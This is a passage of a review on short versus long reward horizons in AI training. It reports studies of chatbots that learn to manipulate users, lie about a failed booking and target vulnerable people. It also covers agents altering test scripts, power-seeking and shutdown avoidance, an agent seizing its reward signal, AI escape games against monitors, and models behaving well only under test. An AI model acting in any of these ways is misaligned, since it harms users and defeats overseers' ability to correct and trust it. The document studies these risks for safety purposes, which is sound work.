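The judge prefers this policy's conversations to any rival's at least half the time. The method can handle cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. For each reply it trains on, the algorithm estimates the chance that the finished conversation will win its comparison, so a clarifying question gets credit for the better answer it made possible.

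Shani and colleagues tested the idea with a model that played a teacher. Its simulated student preferred a particular style of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher had to discover which. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, judged the lessons. For comparison, they also trained a teacher on single replies, with a judge that considered each reply's likely effect on the rest of the lesson. This is close to MONA, because the judge considers later effects while the training optimises only the current reply.

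When both methods used a reward model, the teacher trained on whole conversations won 55% of comparisons with a small language model and 82% with a larger one. The new algorithm won 72% and more than 90%. This suggests that myopic training can make a model much less capable, even when the judge tries to look ahead. But Gemini Ultra's preferences both guided the training and defined success, so the experiment couldn't show whether the longer horizon made the teacher better at exploiting a bad judge.

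A second comparison helps to separate the effect of hindsight from that of the optimisation horizon. Shani and colleagues played out the lesson after each of two possible replies, judged the finished lessons and used the result to train single replies. Whole-conversation training still beat this method 59% of the time when a smaller model judged. The researchers suspect that judgements of single replies become outdated as the teacher's later behaviour changes.

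By 2025 there were several methods of this kind, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes versions of DPO that learn from whole conversations. Results since then have depended heavily on the simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training over several turns consistently matched or beat training on single replies to real conversations only when the simulated user behaved enough like a person. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses both kinds of feedback. Its agent learns from the results of complete conversations and gets coaching notes on individual replies, based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions.

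Long-horizon optimisation can also use immediate judgements. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user or an outside judge rates each reply immediately, and the assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the conversation. The assistant can accept a lower rating on one reply to get higher ratings later, but nobody in the process has seen whether its advice worked.

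### When the agent gains by changing the person

If later reactions count towards an agent's score, it can raise that score by improving the outcome or by changing how the person reacts. In another test by Shani and colleagues, the agent sold cars and its reward was the sale price, so it could increase its reward by persuading customers to pay more.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

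- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
- When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When a user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

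The smoking example shows how rewarding a chatbot for a user's later reactions can go wrong. The simulated user tries the cigarette, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly, so the first reply earns its reward by changing what the person does. Two exchanges are enough for this to happen. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that not every user would realistically have a good experience, but they think a chatbot could learn which users would.

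They tested that kind of targeting in the therapy conversations. They made only 2% of the users vulnerable, describing them in the prompt as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training didn't change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the targeting in chatbots that learn empathy from user satisfaction. It contrasts this with the more common case, where the chatbot can't see which users are seeking validation.

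Two safeguards had limited effect. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to discourage the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

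These results don't show that a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that they didn't find this reassuring. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Their main results come from nearly myopic training, so the results are evidence against immediate user feedback at least as much as against later reactions.

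### Whether a short horizon removes the incentive

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores the whole episode. In their version, the person's reward function can change from step to step, and the agent's actions can influence those changes.

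One of their examples is a recommender system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea at first, so he scores the first conspiracy video −100. Once he believes in the conspiracies, he scores each further video 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, compared with 0 if the system does nothing. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions at each moment therefore gains by converting him only if its horizon is at least three steps.

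Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where an agent can permanently change a person's reward function. If the agent can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it could without the change, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. A shorter horizon can remove this incentive because the agent may not have time to influence the person or to benefit from doing so.

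A short horizon does not remove every incentive to influence people, and it can create new ones. Clickbait earns an immediate click but makes the user trust the recommendations less. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon accounts for the loss of trust and avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all these incentives.

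Carroll and colleagues say that hindsight has its own weakness, because judging by final preferences leaves the agent free to influence people in any way. Suppose Bob judges everything by the preferences he has at the end. The agent is then rewarded for converting him, even with a horizon of one step, because he gives the rating after his preferences have changed, when he no longer objects.

The shopping experiments avoided this problem because the user's requirement stayed the same. The user was wrong about a fact, and hindsight corrected the mistake. If a chatbot changes what somebody wants, that person may approve of the change in hindsight. Hindsight is therefore much more convincing on questions such as whether a product worked than on how a person should live.

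Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find problems with all of them. Using only the person's original preferences can trap them in those preferences or push them into a life they will hate. For example, a man's greatest ambition might be to become a poet, even though he would be miserable as one. The safest rule allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. In some cases, including Bob's, this rule can forbid everything the AI could do.

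### Combining hindsight with a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues agree that immediate human ratings can reward sycophancy, which MONA can't fix because sycophancy takes only one step. They would rather improve the evaluator for future superhuman systems than use hindsight, which brought back discrimination by nationality in their loan experiment.

The loan and shopping experiments seem to conflict because they used different measures of success. In both, the agent's words influenced somebody's decision, and the outcome of that decision influenced the feedback. Rewarding the shopping outcome improved the advice because it measured what the user needed. The loan outcome rewarded discrimination, so using it in the approval reinforced discrimination. Hindsight helps when the evaluator can tell good outcomes from bad ones, but it can do harm when a bad outcome looks good.

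In the PPO version of the shopping experiment, hindsight judgements trained a reward model, which then scored new replies without waiting for their outcomes. A developer could combine hindsight feedback with myopic training by using such a reward model as the overseer and still optimising each reply separately. The agent would get no credit for rewards it arranged to collect at later steps, and the overseer would have learned from past cases that confident advice often disappoints.

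The combination would be most useful where consequences arrive quickly and people can check them, as with a purchase or a booking. It would be riskier if the overseer was trained on cases containing unnoticed hacks, because the overseer might then learn to approve their first steps. Researchers have not yet tested the combination on tasks where an agent could both flatter the user and prepare a longer hack.

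## The case for strengthening the judge: recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision

Hindsight feedback and far-sighted approval both fail when the evaluator doesn't recognise what is wrong with the work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed training AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. They kept ordinary RL with its long optimisation horizon.

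Leike and colleagues kept it for much the same reason that Ngo later gave for preferring ordinary RL to approval, which is that the user only has to recognise a good result. They argued that an agent typically won't become much better than people if users have to score each action by its long-run value. Their remedy for an agent that exploits a faulty reward is a better reward model, but they thought the uncertainty about whether this would work in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

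### AI systems that help people judge

Recursive reward modelling repeats the same procedure on harder and harder tasks:

1. People judge work on tasks they can evaluate without help. Their judgements train a reward model, which trains the first agent, A₁.
2. A₁ helps people evaluate work on a harder task, for example by summarising a large amount of data or solving a small part of the problem. The assisted judgements train a second agent, A₂.
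3. A₂ helps people evaluate a harder task still, and so on.

Suppose a developer wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft to give feedback would be slow and expensive. A helper agent could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the helper by ordinary reward modelling. If the helper's notes show that a character who died in chapter 4 makes a speech in chapter 30, the user can mark the draft down without reading either chapter.

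The notes have to cover everything that matters. If the helper doesn't check for plagiarism, the novelist agent can copy another book without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation, while another looks for anything the division leaves out.

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, scientists routinely review papers they could not have written. In computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues accept that there are exceptions, such as bare yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to work out. An explanation usually makes such answers easier to check.

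The network example is unusually favourable, because an invalid trip can't pass the check. A flawed argument can still persuade a reader, and a summary can make a novel seem better than it is. Leike and colleagues also say that people find it hard to evaluate delayed effects, such as those of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. A helper could at best improve people's forecasts of these effects.

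### Whether mistakes build up

With each round, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and depend more on earlier agents. Leike and colleagues left open whether the agents' mistakes would accumulate. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of producing an agent that misleads the next round, and nobody corrects the mistake. The chance that all ten rounds go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would be about 90% with a 1% failure rate and 35% with a 10% failure rate.

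Mistakes need not be so final. Suppose instead that each round introduces new mistakes in 2% of judgements, and that every mistake in the helper's work leads to m mistakes in the next round:

error rate in this round = 2% + m × error rate in the previous round.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 26.4% |

If people catch half the inherited mistakes, so that m is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If mistakes multiply, a small initial rate soon becomes a large one. Leike and colleagues suggested reducing the effect of mistakes by using several agents together and training agents to look for errors. If developers could keep the errors within a limit, they could argue step by step that every agent in the series is safe, as in a proof by induction.

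A low average error rate would not be enough if a helper was deceptive, because it could give accurate advice on every test case and still mislead people on a case that matters more. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes getting an accurate reward model from detecting deceptive or disastrous behaviour in the reward model and the agent. For the second problem, it says people need tools for looking inside both systems.

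### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Leike, tried a version of the method on novels. They divided each book into short passages. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, people compared two summaries of the same material, and their choices trained a reward model. These people never had to read the book. Reading it would have made each comparison more than 50 times as expensive.

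The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries of it. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. The model's average score was well below that of the human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

Mistakes did build up, and summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than summaries at any single stage. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. People at the next stage judged a summary only against the summaries it was based on, so repeating the proposal would have looked correct to them. The method made such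 mistakes easier to investigate, because anyone who doubted a fact could trace it back to the original text.

More training at the higher levels did not solve the problem. Models trained only on the first section of each book did about as well as models trained on every level, and the last fully trained model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected this was partly because the model kept receiving summaries unlike those it had trained on.

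Wu and colleagues' experiment combined assisted evaluation with a short horizon, so it is only partly an alternative to myopic training, and it can't show whether assisted evaluation would make a long horizon safe. They treated each summary as a separate episode and passed no reward from one to another, so the model had no incentive to distort a chapter summary to make the final summary look better. The experiment does show one drawback of judging the pieces separately. Small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if resentment is a major theme of the book.

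### When the agent is stronger than the judge

A helper can also criticise work directly. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they had missed, including flaws in summaries written to be misleading. But the models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, so a lack of criticism doesn't prove that the work is sound.

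The way developers train helpers could make this worse. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. It attributes this to a mixture of habits that worked in training, not to sabotage. A helper with such habits might write a review that looks thorough, and an overworked evaluator would reward it.

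Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the two sides. They set language models against each other in four games. In each, one model acted as the overseer and its opponent tried to defeat the oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right.
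- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, while another plays its monitor.

They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A gap of 400 points means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. With that gap between the first overseer and the final opponent, the researchers estimated these success rates for oversight:

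| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Wargames | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The trends are more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better while stronger opponents gained little. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

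The estimates already allow for overseeing in stages, where each model that passes inspection becomes the overseer of a stronger one. In the formula that Engels and colleagues use, an overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the opponent's lead in that particular game, and the success rate for the whole series is the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose an overseer leads by 600 points when both sides have equal general ability, but the final opponent's general ability is 1,000 points above the first overseer's. If one point of general ability is worth one point in the game, dividing the gap equally gives these results:

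| Stages | Opponent's lead at each stage | Success at each stage | Success at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | −100 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | −400 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | −500 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | −550 | 96% | 44% |

Adding stages helps at first because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level. Beyond some point, the extra chances to fail outweigh this benefit. Engels and colleagues find that a single stage works best if the opponent has the advantage even at equal ability.

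These calculations treat the stages as independent, although a mistake at one stage could cause others later. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and deception that develops during training may differ from deception on instruction. The results are more useful as evidence that assistance has limits than as a forecast of how often real oversight would fail.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is a later attempt to help a weaker judge. Two AI consultants advise the judge, who may be less capable than both. The formal model assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree, and otherwise nearly always chooses one of their two answers. Such a judge can seldom correct a mistake that both consultants make. As with Turner's series of approvals, the protection depends on whether the consultants' mistakes are independent,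 and two copies of one model may well make the same ones.

### Judging the reasoning or the answer

Developers can also strengthen a judge by giving it smaller pieces of work to check. *Outcome supervision* provides feedback only on the final result, such as the answer to a mathematical problem, while *process supervision* provides feedback on each step of the reasoning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic. They recorded how often the final answer was wrong, and how often people found a mistake in the reasoning behind a correct answer. In one such case, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still calculated the right number of face masks.

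For each problem, the model generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be correct, while a process reward model learns from human labels whether the steps so far are correct.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
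| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers directly got many answers right but left more bad reasoning. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on outcomes did almost as well as those trained on steps. The outcome-trained models' predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%, probably because recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not happen outside mathematics. A model can get a high rating by manipulating a user, whereas bad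 reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer.

The last row of the table is also a test of myopic training. The researchers treated each step as its own episode, generated 96 possible next steps and kept the one that the process reward model rated highest. At least on short arithmetic problems, this did about as well as selecting whole solutions, given the noise in the results.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder mathematics with far more data in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), collecting about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, and reducing one of them to 20% lowers the score to 17%.

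When this model chose among many solutions generated by a version of GPT-4, it selected a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

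"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not use either of its reward models to train the system that wrote the solutions. Its results show which judge was better at choosing from a fixed set of solutions, not which would withstand an agent learning to exploit it. The people who labelled the steps could also see the correct final answer, so their judgements didn't rely on foresight alone.

### Step scores that come from the outcome

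Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon began to generate them automatically, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods that use Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. In these methods, a model finishes a partial solution many times, and the latest step is scored by the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75.

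Researchers have since extended step scores to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that an agent's action is often not clearly right or wrong, so developers estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome. Other researchers train step judges with formal verification tools. Developers also train models on final results that a program can check, without a learned judge.

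A score for each step may look like the approval used in MONA, but it has a different effect if it comes from outcomes. Return to the agent that is repairing a program, and suppose the developer finishes the task eight times after each possible first step:

| First step | Attempts that pass the final tests | Score from outcomes | An overseer's opinion of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Acceptable |
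| Reading the code | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Useful |
| Altering the test script | 8 of 8 | 1 | No reason to do this |

An agent trained on the outcome scores at γ = 0 learns to alter the script. Training optimises only one step at a time, but each score already includes what happened later. The score estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a and then continuing as the agent currently would. Choosing the action with the highest Q, estimating the values again and repeating is policy iteration, a standard algorithm for ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues also describe the least safe way to construct approval as policy iteration.

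*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that a judge trained to check whole solutions may overlook where an unfinished solution is leading. Training the judge to predict the outcome corrects this and makes it more useful for planning. But a judge that predicts outcomes also rewards steps that prepare a hack nobody has noticed.

Training with a process reward model is therefore not necessarily myopic in the sense that matters for safety. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that developers can build a step-level reward model without collecting step-level data. To remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, developers have to keep later results out of both the step scores and the optimisation.

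A step judge with no access to outcomes can still make mistakes that an agent learns to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing learned judges, where possible, with fixed checks on the form of each step's input and output. Such a check might confirm that a step returned a list of dates, but not that they were the right dates or that the agent had a good reason to look them up.

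### Automating the design of rewards

Other researchers have tried to automate the design of the reward itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017. Their agent treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. It estimates

P(true reward given written reward) ∝ P(written reward given true reward) × P(true reward).

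Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without considering lava. The reward contains no useful information about lava, so the robot remains uncertain about its value. If crossing lava would save 5 points, and the designer is equally likely to value it at 0 or −100, the expected value is 5 − 50 = −45 and the robot goes around. The written reward ties the robot's inference to human judgement, but the inference can still go wrong if the robot misunderstands how designers choose rewards or never considers the possibility that matters.

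*Eureka*, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write rewards for simulated robots. The model writes several reward functions as computer code, and the system trains a robot on each. The system then scores the robots on a separate measure of the task, and the model uses the scores to revise the best reward function. On most of the tasks in the original experiments, the resulting rewards worked better than those written by human experts.

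The separate task score ties this loop to human intentions. If the score is wrong, the loop quickly finds rewards that exploit the error. If it measured success by points in CoastRunners, for example, it would favour a reward that trained the boat to circle.

Models can also grade their own replies during training. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several replies to each prompt and score them according to written instructions. They trained the model on its own preferences, then repeated the process with the improved model. The first round relied on human examples and the grading instructions, but no new human judgements corrected the later rounds. If such a model slightly prefers long replies, it learns to write longer ones and may carry the same preference into the next round. As with recursive reward modelling, the result depends on whether each round reduces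 inherited mistakes or multiplies them.

New human feedback during training can help limit this drift. Leike and colleagues recommended it because agents learn to exploit a fixed reward model. People would have to examine new examples themselves, including some that the automated judge rates highly. If they see only the judge's summary, its mistakes can affect their assessment too.

### How long better graders might help

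In November 2026, Christiano gave this approach a limited endorsement. According to Patel, he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

A few generations may pass quickly. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. Patel writes that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution themselves while AI is improving rapidly. People would then have to decide whether to trust safety research by systems more capable than themselves, with help from other AI systems that they would also have to trust.

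## The case for not building long-horizon planners

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, thinks that no chain of AI overseers would keep a sufficiently capable agent under control if the agents in the chain learned by ordinary RL. He said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that the most powerful agent could seize the system that delivers rewards and set every agent's reward to the maximum, including its overseers'. The overseers could collude just by doing nothing. Cohen has therefore looked for ways to limit agents' horizons through both agent design and law.

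### Why a long horizon favours staying switched on

Part of the theory behind this view concerns what most goals have in common. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how an agent would behave in a known environment if its reward function could be almost anything. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a given state by taking the best return available from that state under each of many reward functions and averaging the results.

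Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor and then chooses one of n rooms to stay in. Each place, including shutdown, gives its own fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that going right is the better choice is

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × n/(n + 1),

where 1/2 is the average reward of the corridor and n/(n + 1) is the average reward of the best room.

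| γ | Right is better, with 3 rooms | Right is better, with 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 99.0% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the corridor with shutdown, so the number of rooms makes no difference. At γ = 1, only the agent's final place matters, and shutdown is one of many places it could end up.

The general theorems don't require rewards to be random. If a reward function makes shutdown the best final place, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms produces a function that makes that room best. Every function that makes shutdown best can therefore be matched with one that makes staying on best, so shutdown can't be best under most rearrangements of the rewards.

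Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, which is how they treat a discount factor of γ = 1. The main condition is that avoiding shutdown lets the agent reach more final situations. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour keeping away from the ghosts, including functions very different from the game's score.

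Another theorem holds for every value of γ, but its condition is harder to satisfy. The options that follow one action must include an exact copy of the options that follow the other, with the same timing. Keeping more options open is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the alternative is. At γ = 0 the two actions may only tie, but a horizon of several steps can be enough to favour the action with more options.

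These results describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorems also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems give a reason to worry about careless long-run rewards, but we can't use them to estimate how often a carefully chosen reward would go wrong.

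### An agent that takes over its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that trouble is likely even if the designers give the right rewards at the right times. Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward.

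The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can find out which one determines the reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. The reward then follows the camera, so the agent starts to maximise the number the camera sees. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents and from people, so it ends up competing with people for all the energy on Earth.

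The argument concerns agents that plan over the long term in an environment they have to learn about. It needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
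3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that the third assumption could fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because it would have little reason to consider that its reward comes from a memory cell in a computer. But he expects agents that work in the economy to model the real world, including the machines that store their rewards.

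Critics reply that an agent might understand where its reward comes from without wanting to control it. A monk, for example, can believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen responds by imagining an agent that has to master a series of unfamiliar video games. It can succeed only by working out what produces reward and then pursuing it, and he expects it to use the same strategy elsewhere. His example shows that a very capable agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately. It is weaker evidence that the agent would do so everywhere, because that depends on the goals it acquires in training.

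A short horizon makes the fourth assumption less plausible, because the test takes up a larger share of that horizon. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.5 per step. To test the camera, it gives up three steps of reward, or 1.5 in total, for a 50% chance of raising its reward to 1 on every step after the test. The test increases expected total reward only if the agent has more than nine steps left, including the three spent testing. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 248.

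This protection disappears if tampering is quick, as with the assistant that overwrites its own ratings in a single action. Even so, when Cohen rejects the main safety proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind, he makes exceptions for myopic agents and for agents whose training keeps them very close to imitating people. He thinks training on approval limits an agent's ability, because an agent trained on people's estimates of each action's long-run value would behave much like an imitation of a person who thinks carefully before acting.

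### The sealed room

Three years earlier, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed an agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.

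BoMAI is myopic in a looser sense than an agent trained with MONA. It maximises the sum of its rewards over an episode, which can last many steps, and ignores every reward after that. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the door opens only after the computer has ended the episode and recorded a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

The order matters because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. By the time the operator can carry out a plan or pass on a message, the agent's rewards for that episode are already fixed. If the episode continued after the door opened, the agent could increase its later rewards by persuading the operator to do something outside.

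This removes the incentive in fact, but the agent also has to learn that it is gone. Its experience fits two explanations equally well: its reward could be the number the operator gives, or the number the computer stores. If it settled on the second, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later altered the stored number. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to

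β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

At β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of 1,024. An explanation in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room.

On this basis, Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- The agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes. It asks for the mentor less and less often.
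- As the memory penalty gets stronger, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles on explanations in which its effects on the outside world can't change its current rewards.

The first result assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about the world and about how the mentor acts. The second also assumes that accurate explanations involving outside influence need more memory than the true one, and that nobody tampers with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of test environments, those for larger environments used more memory.

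Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The safety result also holds only eventually, but Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Their agent could still deceive the operator, since a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one. They don't consider this dangerous, because people who discovered the mistake could return with a better-informed team and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. That seems reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for a faulty drug or engineering design that people use widely before they find the fault.

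Cohen said on the podcast that people could build a boxed agent of this general kind, but that the sealed room would make it inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy. In his essay, he doubts that many developers would accept the inconvenience unless regulation required it.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes such regulation. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The proposal covers *long-term planning agents*, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to favour those with better expected results for a given goal over a long period. Agents trained by ordinary RL over long horizons are the central example.

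The ban would stop developers from building any such agent that is capable enough to escape human control, and governments would strictly control the resources needed to build one. Cohen told the podcast that regulators would have to judge capability by proxies, and that they should relax the rules once researchers can show that a particular kind of agent is safe. He accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even very beneficial, but says nobody yet knows how to identify or build them.

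Cohen and colleagues want the ban to come before any test of a finished agent because they think testing won't reveal the danger. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape, it may succeed. If they give it a fake chance, a sufficiently capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release. Good results from weaker agents would then be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. Cohen prefers to build systems that imitate people. He thinks a chain of such systems overseeing one another would be much like an organisation of people.

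A regulator would still have to define long-horizon planning. Limiting the discount factor γ or the episode length would miss agents whose score for each step is based on the eventual outcome, so a workable rule would have to cover where the scores come from as well as the training algorithm.

Cohen himself is not confident that legislation will succeed. In his essay, he gave deliberately optimistic estimates of a 30% chance that every wealthy country where developers would want to live passes a suitable law, and a 20% chance that governments enforce such laws successfully.

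### Could short-horizon systems do most of the work?

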